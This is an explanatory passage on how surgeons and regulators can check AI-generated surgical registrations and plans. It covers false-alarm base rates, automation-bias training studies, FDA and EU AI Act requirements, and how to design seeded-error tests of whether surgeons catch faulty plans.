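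This is a good trade-off, though Xiang came to prefer the rule only after seeing the results, and most of the X-rays were simulated. On real X-rays of five cadaver pelvises, none of the declarations was false, but those pelvises were intact. The rule can also fail when every X-ray shares the same mistake. When Xiang gave the software slightly wrong fragment outlines in 15 cases, 21% of its declarations were false, compared with 10% when the outlines were correct. The sample is too small to be sure of the increase, but an increase would be expected because a wrong outline distorts every view in the same way and may not make the estimate jump.

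*Landmark-Free and Scale-Blind Multi-View Registration of Preoperative Liver Models to Intraoperative Surfaces* (2026) describes a related approach for liver surgery, in which software computes several candidate alignments and withholds a result when they differ too much. Computing the full set takes about two seconds, so the check adds little delay. It has the same weakness, since candidates that start from the same faulty liver model can all give the same wrong alignment.

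### Why most alarms are false

Even a good detector will raise mostly false alarms if errors are rare. Let p be the share of registrations that are wrong, s the share of wrong registrations that set off the alarm, and f the share of correct ones that do. Then

share of alarms that are true = s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

Suppose the alarm catches 95% of wrong registrations and goes off for 5% of correct ones. In 10,000 registrations, it would perform as follows:

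| Share of registrations that are wrong | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| 2% | 190 | 490 | 28% |
| 0.2% | 19 | 499 | 4% |

The alarm performs equally well in every row. For half of all alarms to be true, f must be below 1.9% when 2% of registrations are wrong, and below 0.19% when 0.2% are wrong. So as registration becomes more reliable, each alarm is less likely to be true unless developers reduce false alarms at the same pace.

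A larger share of a detector's alarms can be false in a hospital than in a test if bad registrations are rarer in the hospital. In one of Xiang's analyses, 218 of 1,652 registrations were bad. The checks blocked about 196 of these and 304 of the other 1,434, so 39% of the blocked registrations were bad. If only 2% of registrations were bad, as in the invented example used earlier, the same checks would block 226 out of 1,000, and only 18 of those, about one in 13, would be bad.

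A false alarm does less harm if the team responds with a quick second check instead of a new scan. The next table combines the hypothetical alarm with the hypothetical pointer check described earlier, which catches 75% of errors and rejects 5% of good registrations. It covers 1,000 registrations, 20 of them wrong, and assumes the alarm's errors are independent of the pointer check's.

| When the team repeats the scan | Wrong, caught | Wrong, missed | Correct, rejected |
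|---|---|---|---|
| The pointer check fails | 15 | 5 | 49 |
| The alarm goes off | 19 | 1 | 49 |
| Either happens | 20 | 0 | 96 |
| The alarm goes off and the pointer check then fails | 14 | 6 | 2 |

The last policy almost eliminates needless scans but misses six errors, because the team dismisses some true alarms after the pointer check. That may be good enough in a wide lumbar pedicle, but near the spinal cord the team might prefer to scan after every alarm. At 10 to 15 minutes a scan, the 49 needless scans would take between 8 and 12 hours per 1,000 registrations.

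A hard stop prevents the surgeon from continuing until someone resolves the alarm. The team can't overlook it, but every false alarm interrupts the operation, as happened with navigated control. A hard stop makes most sense for events that software can detect with few false alarms, such as a large shift between the frame and the surveillance marker. A weak signal, such as a slightly poor image match, is better used to prompt a landmark check.

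### Practising with an aid that fails

Telling people that an aid can fail has little effect, but letting them experience a failure may work better. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey) describes an earlier experiment by the same group with an aid that diagnoses faults in a simulated technical system. Participants who encountered false diagnoses during training later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than those who were only told that it might fail. But they did not look for faults more often when the aid reported nothing, so the training had not prepared them for a fault that the aid missed.

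In 2008, the group ran the reverse experiment. Twenty-four engineering students learned to supervise the air supply of a simulated spacecraft. The researchers excluded one who hadn't followed the instructions. The students first learned to find and repair faults by hand, then spent an hour practising with an aid that raised an alarm, named the fault and recommended a repair. During practice, the aid missed two of the ten faults for half of the students and worked perfectly for the rest. The experimenter made sure that the first half found out about the misses. The researchers had told both groups that the aid could fail and that they should check it.

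The test that followed contained 14 faults. The aid handled 11 of them correctly, missed the 10th and 13th, and misdiagnosed the 14th.

| | Met missed faults in training | Only warned |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for information per minute while the aid reported no fault | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Failed to notice the first missed fault | 18% | 80% |
| Failed to notice the second missed fault | 18% | 22% |

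The training had a large effect on the first missed fault, although the groups were so small that 18% was probably two people out of eleven. By the second missed fault, those who had only been warned had nearly caught up, apparently because they had learned the same lesson from the first. In surgery, learning this way could harm a patient.

The training did not help participants reject the false diagnosis. Seventy-four percent followed it, split almost equally between the two groups. Most of them had not looked at all the evidence they needed, but about a fifth had requested every relevant reading and still carried out the wrong repair, so more checking would not have helped them.

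Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every function that people rely on. In surgical navigation, this would mean practising with a knocked frame, a mislabelled vertebra and a poor screw plan, since experience with one may not make surgeons check for the others. A simulator could easily create such an error by shifting the registration by a few millimetres without telling the trainee. No published trial appears to have trained surgeons with deliberately wrong guidance and then tested them on a new error. The spacecraft experiment tested people on the same day as their training, in which the aid missed a fifth of the faults. It is unknown whether the habit of checking would last through months of work with guidance that almost never fails.

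### Answering before the system does

For the people who saw the evidence and followed the aid anyway, the order in which they see information may matter more than the amount. An interface can have surgeons record their own judgement before it shows the system's output. In a pointer check, for example, the surgeon could touch a landmark while the screen hides the tip, mark on the scan where the tip should be, and only then see where the system places it. The surgeon doesn't have to decide whether the displayed position looks right, and the software can measure the gap between the two positions.

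The same approach could help with learned plans. In the invented knee operation described earlier, the network mislabeled a bone spur as a landmark, which put one end of the reference line 4 mm too far back. A surgeon who had marked the landmark on the original scan before seeing the network's label would have had a good chance of noticing the error. Marking a few landmarks takes perhaps a minute, while drawing up a complete plan first would use up much of the time the software saves.

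This idea is promising, but no one seems to have tested it in a trial of surgical guidance. It could also produce many false alarms. If surgeons' own marks vary by 3 mm, a 4 mm gap will often be the surgeon's error, and surgeons who find that the error is usually theirs may soon start marking carelessly.

### Should people check better, or should software check instead?

Some researchers want to make people better at checking. *Human-AI Collaboration and Explainability for 2D/3D Registration Quality Assurance* predicts that staff without traditional clinical titles will increasingly verify algorithms, and argues that they need clear evidence of how the software reached its result. The explanations tested so far have not reliably helped people catch the software's mistakes. O'Keeffe's commentary *The digital scalpel* (2026) argues that surgeons must preserve the skill to operate without AI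 and should use it as a second pair of eyes. The best experimental evidence for making people better at checking is the fall from 80% to 18% that one hour of practice produced in Bahner and colleagues' study.

Others would rather remove the need for human checking, and their evidence comes from closer to the operating room. In *Automatic image registration on intraoperative CBCT compared to Surface Matching registration*, surgeons with long experience of navigation registered the spine by tracing the bone's surface, and in five cases this matched a vertebra to its neighbour on the scan. Automatic registration with a new scan in the operating room avoids that mistake, because nobody has to match the bone's shape to an older scan. But the researchers took all their measurements on the vertebra that carried the frame, so the study can't show whether automatic registration stays accurate further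 away. Xiang's rule is the other strong example, since it removed about four-fifths of the false declarations without requiring anyone to be more attentive.

O'Keeffe describes a similar result from gallbladder surgery, where surgeons should clearly identify certain structures before they cut. An AI system did not confirm the identification in any case where inflammation or distorted anatomy had prevented it. But almost all such evidence comes from planned operations at single hospitals, and O'Keeffe expects the software to fail most often in badly inflamed cases, where surgeons need the most help.

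The choice between an automatic check and a pointer check depends largely on what share of errors the software can't detect at all. Suppose the automatic check catches 95% of the errors it is designed for and none of the others, while the pointer check catches 75% of both kinds. If surgeons stop using the pointer once they have the automatic check, patients are better off only if undetectable errors make up less than about 21% of the total. At 10%, the automatic check alone misses 14.5% of errors, compared with 25% for the pointer. At 40%, it misses 43%. Using both would cut the misses to about 4% and 11%, if the two checks fail independently, but surgeons would have to keep using the pointer even after the software had checked the guidance. Nobody has measured what share of guidance errors current automatic checks can't detect.

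## Should learned planning systems be tested on whether users catch their errors?

Manufacturers sell learned planning systems such as Stealth AXiS on the understanding that a surgeon will review each plan, which makes that review one of the system's safeguards. But nobody appears to have published how often surgeons miss a dangerous screw or implant plan. The case for testing is that a manufacturer shouldn't rely on a safeguard without knowing how often it fails.

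### Two error rates, multiplied

The share of plans that reach the patient with an error still in them depends on both the software and the person who reviews its output:

uncaught error rate = system error rate × share of errors that users miss

Two invented systems show why the first factor alone can mislead a buyer. The table covers 10,000 plans from each.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
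| Plans with an error | 200 (2%) | 50 (0.5%) |
| Share of errors that surgeons miss | 20% | 90% |
| Errors caught | 160 | 5 |
| Errors that reach the patient | 40 (0.4%) | 45 (0.45%) |

System B makes a quarter as many errors as system A, but slightly more of its errors reach patients. Real systems may not differ this much in how many errors surgeons miss. But the prevalence effect and research on complacency both suggest that surgeons will miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer, so part of any improvement in the software may be lost during review.

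The uncaught error rate also depends on the kinds of error a system makes. Suppose 1.5% of a third system's plans contain an obvious error, which surgeons miss 5% of the time, and another 0.5% contain a subtle one, which they miss 80% of the time. The uncaught error rate is 0.075% + 0.4%, or 0.475%. An update then removes every obvious error. The developer can truthfully say that the software makes 75% fewer errors, but the uncaught error rate has fallen only to 0.4%, or by about a sixth. A test of the software alone would not show that surgeons were already catching most of the errors the update removed.

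### What the rules require

None of the main American, European or international rules explicitly requires manufacturers to plant errors in a planning system's output and count how many users miss them, though some come close.

The basic US document is the FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016). It recommends that manufacturers identify every critical task, meaning one that could cause serious harm if a user did it wrongly or not at all. Reviewing a surgical plan fits that definition. The FDA recommends that manufacturers then have representative users perform all critical tasks with the finished product under realistic conditions. It also recommends testing rare situations in which a mistake could cause serious harm, so an FDA reviewer could reasonably ask a manufacturer to include a faulty plan.

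The document, however, describes the testing as "primarily a qualitative rather than a quantitative exercise", meant to find and correct flaws in the interface. It doesn't call for a miss rate or set a numerical pass mark, and it generally recommends at least 15 participants from each group of users. Manufacturers can depart from these recommendations if they meet the legal requirements in another way.

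Tests of the algorithm and of the interface may also both overlook faulty plans. The 2016 document excludes from its definition of "use error" any result caused solely by a device failure. A manufacturer could argue that a bad plan is a device failure and belongs in the tests of the algorithm. But the device isn't the sole cause of the harm if the manufacturer expected the surgeon to catch the error. Unless someone settles the point, the engineers who test the model and the specialists who test the interface can each assume that the other group has dealt with faulty plans.

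The FDA revised the document in August 2026. Research Collective, a human factors consultancy, reports that the agency updated the definitions but left the process largely unchanged. Emergo by UL (2026), another consultancy, also found no fundamental change in what the agency expects from validation testing.

A second guidance, from May 2026, covers how much of this work a manufacturer has to submit. Lenz (2026), in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*, explains that under the earlier draft, manufacturers would have submitted test data whenever a new product had critical tasks or a modification affected them. The final version lets a manufacturer leave out the data if it can justify this by the interface's history of use, its simplicity and the adequacy of existing safeguards. For modified devices, according to Al-Faruque (2026), in *FDA provides additional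 examples, clarity in human factors guidance*, the justification should include objective evidence that the existing safeguards still work. If the surgeon's review is one of those safeguards, a seeded-error test would provide that evidence.

FDA staff presented a contrary example in July 2026. In the transcript, the FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), a company changes how well its software detects lesions in the gut but leaves the interface alone. The company needs to submit only a conclusion and a short summary of its human factors evaluation. That is reasonable if users respond to the new version's errors as they did to the old one's. But an update that leaves the interface alone can still change which errors users see and how often, as in the third invented system.

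The staff stressed that the submission category determines what a company sends to the FDA, not what testing it should do. Lenz adds that FDA reviewers usually expect to see human factors results, and that inspectors may look more closely at data a company chose not to submit. So a company that tests users after each update has some reason to keep the results, but the rules don't require it to plant errors in those tests.

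The FDA's guidance on AI in devices is less settled. The agency published a draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, in January 2025. Al-Faruque (2025), in *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*, describes it as 67 pages on managing a product over its whole life, including its user interface and risks. The final version was on the FDA's secondary list of planned guidance for fiscal 2026, but it doesn't appear to have come out by early October 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that both topics are among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal 2027. In a 2021 set of principles, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators asked developers to focus on how well the person and the AI perform as a team, but they didn't prescribe a test.

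IEC 62366-1, the international usability standard for medical devices, sets out a process much like the FDA's. The manufacturer identifies the situations in which a use error could lead to harm, improves the interface during development, and then tests whether people can use the finished version safely. The manufacturer chooses which of those situations to test and decides in advance what counts as success. It could test whether surgeons notice that a plan is for the wrong vertebra, but the standard doesn't require this or set a minimum number of participants.

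Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which addresses the problem most directly, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must enable the people in charge to detect anomalies, disregard or reverse the system's output, and remain aware of automation bias, which the Act names explicitly. A surgeon who is aware of this bias can still approve a bad plan, and warnings have done little to prevent the bias in experiments. Article 9 requires providers to test their systems against predefined metrics and probabilistic thresholds, but it doesn't list the share of errors that users catch among those metrics.

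Surgical planning software will usually count as high-risk under the EU AI Act if it needs an outside assessment under EU medical device law. The Act's duties for such products were due to apply from August 2027. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, delayed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of these duties would not apply to them directly, so Article 14 in its present form may never apply to surgical planning.

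### How to plant errors in a planning test

A test for software that plans spinal screws could work as follows:

1. The test team runs the software on scans it has never processed, including some with unusual anatomy, and collects the plans that turn out to be wrong. It adds known failures from complaints and recalls.
2. Several surgeons who won't take the test grade each error by the harm it would do if someone carried out the plan. For example, an error might need no treatment, require another operation, or injure the spinal cord. If they can't agree that a plan is unsafe, the team leaves it out.
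3. The team mixes a few faulty plans with many correct ones, and puts the first faulty plan at an unpredictable point.
4. It recruits practising surgeons who would use the product and gives them the normal training. Some time passes before the test, because people forget part of what they have learned.
5. The surgeons agree to take part in a study of surgical planning whose full purpose they will learn afterwards. An ethics committee approves this in advance. Nobody tells the surgeons how many errors to expect or when.
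6. The surgeons work through a full list of cases in the time they would normally have, with the usual interruptions.
7. The team records how many faulty plans the surgeons approve, how many correct plans they reject or make worse, and how long each review takes.
8. Afterwards, the team shows the surgeons the errors they missed and asks what they had looked at.

In the second-last step, the team should count an error as caught only if the surgeon corrects it, rejects the plan because of it, or asks for a check that would reveal it. Lengthening a screw in a plan for the wrong vertebra would not count, because the surgeon would still have missed the error.

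Counting false rejections prevents a manufacturer from passing the test by putting a warning on every screen. Such warnings could lead surgeons to replace good plans with worse ones. A second group of surgeons could plan the same patients' operations without the software. Comparing the two groups' errors would show whether surgeons who review the software's plans do better than surgeons who plan alone.

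How realistic the test setting needs to be depends on the task. Surgeons often review plans at a desk, so an office may be a fair setting for testing that task. Checking an alignment just before drilling may call for a more realistic setting, although Cho and colleagues found that people in a mock operating room were hardly more accurate than people in an office. They suggest virtual reality or modular simulators as cheaper alternatives to a full mock operating room, and also recommend studying time pressure, noise and teamwork.

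### How many surgeons does the test need?

The FDA's figure of 15 participants comes from research on finding problems in an interface. In an experiment by Faulkner that the FDA cites, samples of 15 people found an average of 97% of the known problems in a piece of software, and never less than 90%. Fifteen is therefore a sensible number for discovering that an error is easy to miss. If 20% of surgeons would miss an error, at least one surgeon in a sample of 15 will miss it in 96% of tests.

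Showing that surgeons rarely miss an error takes many more participants. If the true miss rate is m, the probability that all n surgeons catch the error is (1 − m)ⁿ. A perfect result rules out, with 95% confidence, any miss rate for which this probability is below 5%. The upper limit is therefore

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Even if all 15 surgeons in a test catch the error, about 18% of surgeons might still miss it in practice.

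| Miss rate to rule out | Surgeons needed if all catch the error | Surgeons needed if one misses it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% or more | 14 | 22 |
| 10% or more | 29 | 46 |
| 5% or more | 59 | 93 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 |

A good product could easily fail the test with 59 surgeons. If the true miss rate is 2%, the chance that all 59 catch the error is only 30%. The manufacturer could instead recruit 181 surgeons and allow up to four misses, which also rules out a miss rate of 5% or more. The same product would then pass about 70% of the time. For a narrow speciality, recruiting that many surgeons may be impossible.

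The number of surgeons a test needs depends on how often the software makes the error. Suppose a regulator wants a dangerous error to reach fewer than one patient in 1,000. If the software makes the error in 2% of plans, surgeons must miss it less than 5% of the time, and showing this takes at least 59 surgeons. If the software makes it in 0.5% of plans, surgeons must miss it less than 20% of the time, which a test can show with 14 surgeons if they all catch it. A regulator could therefore require larger tests for software that makes more errors, which would also reward developers for improving the model. This works only if the software's error rate has been measured well and surgeons don't catch errors much more often in the test than they would in practice, where the errors are that rare.

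Showing each surgeon several errors reduces the number of surgeons needed, but by less than it might seem. Twenty surgeons who see three errors each give 60 answers, but careful surgeons will tend to catch all three and hurried ones to miss several. If the correlation between answers from the same surgeon is 0.3, the 60 answers contain about as much information as 38 independent ones (60/(1 + 2 × 0.3)). Even if the surgeons caught every error, the test would then rule out only miss rates above about 8%. The later errors are probably also easier to catch, since the first one puts surgeons on alert.

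Keeping errors rare in the test also takes a lot of surgeons' time. If one plan in 50 is faulty and each review takes five minutes, 59 surgeons need a total of 246 hours to see one error each. If one plan in ten is faulty, they need 49 hours, but the test is less like ordinary work.

### What radiotherapy and airports have learned

Radiotherapy offers the closest precedent. A medical physicist normally reviews a treatment plan before the patient receives any radiation, much as a surgeon reviews a proposed screw. In *Utilizing simulated errors in radiotherapy plans to quantify the effectiveness of the physics plan review* (2018), Gopan, Smith and colleagues planted 17 errors in six mock patient charts, choosing errors that scored high for frequency and severity in two incident databases. Eight physicists then reviewed the charts as they normally would.

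The physicists caught 67% of the errors (95% confidence interval 58% to 75%), but their success varied greatly from one error to another.

| Planted error | Share caught | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong centre of treatment in the reference images | 93% | 70% to 99% |
| Planned dose different from the prescribed dose | 92% | 67% to 99% |
| Wrong centre of treatment in the planning software | 38% | 18% to 64% |
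| Wrong CT scan | 0% | 0% to 39% |

The individual figures are rough, and the last one comes from only about six reviews. Even so, a department that learned none of its physicists had noticed the wrong scan would know where to add an automatic check, which it could not have worked out from the 67% average. The charts also contained nearly three errors each, far more than physicists would normally see, so physicists may miss a larger share in practice.

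Many airport baggage scanners test screeners during real work by occasionally inserting a picture of a weapon into the X-ray of a passenger's bag, a method called threat image projection. After the screener responds or runs out of time, a message reveals whether the weapon was planted. In *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) concluded that to judge individual screeners by these results, airports need to pool many results for each person, use a large, representative library of images, and allow for how hard each image is. A weapon's angle and the clutter around it affect whether screeners see it. A surgical test would also need to allow for difficulty, because one manufacturer could choose much easier errors than another.

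Trained screeners show the prevalence effect too. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (2013), Wolfe, Brunelle and colleagues had 125 newly trained American screeners search simulated bags. The screeners found threats more reliably when half the bags contained one than when at most one in 20 did. After the round with frequent threats, in which they also received feedback, they did better in a final round with rare threats than in earlier rare-threat rounds. A surgical test with frequent errors would therefore probably overestimate how well reviewers catch errors in practice, though it might also improve their detection for a while.

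Surgical software could plant errors in routine work, as airport screening does, which would largely solve the problems of realism and cost. But a software fault or an interruption could leave a planted plan in a patient's file, and a surgeon could then carry it out. Airport screening avoids this risk because the false threat image disappears from the screen when the exercise ends. It would be safer to mix past patients' scans into the day's reviews and never alter the plan of someone awaiting surgery.

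### Objections to a requirement

Critics could fairly say that such a test would measure how surgeons behave in tests. Surgeons who know they are being studied will look more carefully than they would at the end of a long week, after 500 correct plans in a row. To keep the test affordable, errors would have to appear often enough that surgeons stay alert. A hospital might therefore learn very little about its own surgeons from a low miss rate in the test.

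This objection casts much more doubt on a passing result than on a failing one. If surgeons miss 40% of dangerous errors when they suspect a test, they are unlikely to do better when they suspect nothing. Most of the known differences make a test easier than practice, although surgeons may be less careful when no patient can be harmed. Comparisons between products are more reliable than absolute figures. If surgeons miss 40% of errors with one interface and 15% with another under the same conditions, the second is probably better in practice too, even if neither figure is accurate.

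Cost is a serious objection, particularly for small companies. At an assumed $300 an hour, the 246 hours of reviewing in the larger test would cost about $74,000, not counting scan preparation or analysis. A company that updates its software twice a year could not repeat the test for every update. Device makers already complain about overlapping demands, and McCarty (2025), in *Device makers wary of FDA guidance for AI-enabled software functions*, reports that two major trade associations considered the draft AI guidance at least partly redundant with existing guidance.

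A regulator can limit the cost by requiring large tests only for errors that could cause severe harm, and by accepting a small comparison with the previous version after a minor update. The FDA has long recommended similar studies for software that marks possible lesions on medical images. Doctors read the same images with and without the software, which shows how well people and software perform together. However, these studies usually rely on errors that the software happens to make on the chosen images.

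A more fundamental objection is that testers can plant only the errors they have thought of, while a learned model may fail on a combination of anatomy and scanner settings that no one has tried. Manufacturers might also train users to recognise the errors in the test library, which would improve surgeons' test scores but not their ability to review plans. The spacecraft experiment by Bahner and colleagues gives this worry some support, because people who had practised with missed faults became better at noticing those but not at rejecting a false diagnosis.

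It would help to test users on failures the model actually produced on new scans, as well as invented errors. An independent body could also hold the library of test cases and regularly replace some of them, so that manufacturers can't tailor their training to it. Truly unknown failures would remain, and regulators shouldn't let people think a pass rules them out. But every safety test has this limit, and if surgeons miss known failures, there is little reason to trust them to catch unknown ones.

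Surgeons have their own reason to be wary of these tests, because the results could help manufacturers shift responsibility for software faults to the people with the least influence on how the software works. Suppose a manufacturer shows that 95% of surgeons caught a certain planted error. If the same error later injures a patient, the company could cite the test and blame the surgeon for missing it.

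Surgeons already bear much of this responsibility, though, because the instructions tell them to review the plan. If no one has measured how often surgeons catch an error, a company can imply that any competent surgeon would have noticed it. Test results could show a court, in a case like the TruDi lawsuits, that many competent surgeons miss it. The 2016 guidance also treats use errors mainly as evidence about the interface. In it, the FDA says that a company can't respond to serious use errors by simply promising more training or rewritten instructions, and must provide data showing that these would work. A regulator could protect surgeons further by requiring companies to publish results for the product and forbidding them to release results for individuals.

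### Would the effort do more good elsewhere?

Some engineers would rather spend the money on the model or on automatic checks. Better software helps every patient and isn't affected by fatigue, while a surgeon's vigilance may fade within months. The FDA's order of preference for reducing risk supports this view, with safer design first, protective measures such as interlocks and alerts second, and warnings and training last.

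In system A, halving the number of errors would lower the uncaught error rate from 0.4% to 0.2%, and so would halving the share that surgeons miss. The company should choose whichever is cheaper, but it can't compare them without knowing how many errors surgeons miss. If a test showed that surgeons miss 90% of mislabelled vertebrae, the company should probably spend its money on an automatic count of the vertebrae. Cho and colleagues' study of AI assistance suggests that companies shouldn't skip this test, because people given a wrong second opinion by software did not reliably reach the right answer.

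The objection does suggest a sensible limit on any requirement. A manufacturer would not need to show that surgeons catch errors if it could show that its plans are safe enough even when surgeons miss every one, because errors are extremely rare or an independent check blocks the dangerous ones. A regulator could require seeded-error tests only from manufacturers that cite the surgeon's review as one reason their product is safe. At present, that would include most makers of surgical planning software.

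Another view is that regulators should judge planning systems by patient outcomes. Outcome trials measure what matters most, and they reflect the effects of every kind of error, including those nobody thought to plant in a test. They also show whether the whole system is better than the alternative. If patients do as well or better with the software, it may not seem to matter that surgeons miss some of its errors.

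Trials are the best way to answer that overall question, but they are poor at detecting rare failures. If one version of a system harmed 0.4% of patients through uncaught errors and another harmed 0.2%, a trial would need about 11,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance. Other complications would obscure the difference and push the number higher. The company would probably have replaced both versions before the trial finished. A seeded-error test needs only a few dozen participants to show a large difference in how many errors surgeons miss, and it can do so without harming anyone.

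Monitoring after release covers far more patients than a trial, and the FDA is considering relying on it more for devices that use generative AI, which produces text or other open-ended output. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency asked, in an August 2026 discussion paper, whether to accept more uncertainty before such a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The agency also raises the idea of evaluating these devices much as hospitals evaluate and credential doctors, and acknowledges that some users might not be able to identify incorrect outputs.

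Hospitals can't use monitoring to record errors that nobody notices. Records of how often surgeons change plans don't solve this problem, because careful and careless reviewers can change plans equally often.

A seeded-error test can make those records much more useful. Suppose surgeons change 2.6% of plans for safety reasons in routine use, and a test shows that they change 80% of unsafe plans and 1% of safe ones. The share of unsafe plans is then

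(2.6% − 1%) / (80% − 1%) ≈ 2%

Since surgeons miss 20% of these, about 0.4% of all plans would reach patients with an error. The estimate is sensitive to false rejections. If surgeons changed 2% of safe plans instead of 1%, the same records would imply that only about 0.8% of plans were unsafe. The test would therefore need hundreds of correct plans as well as enough faulty ones. The hospital would also have to record why surgeons changed each plan, to separate safety corrections from changes made out of preference.
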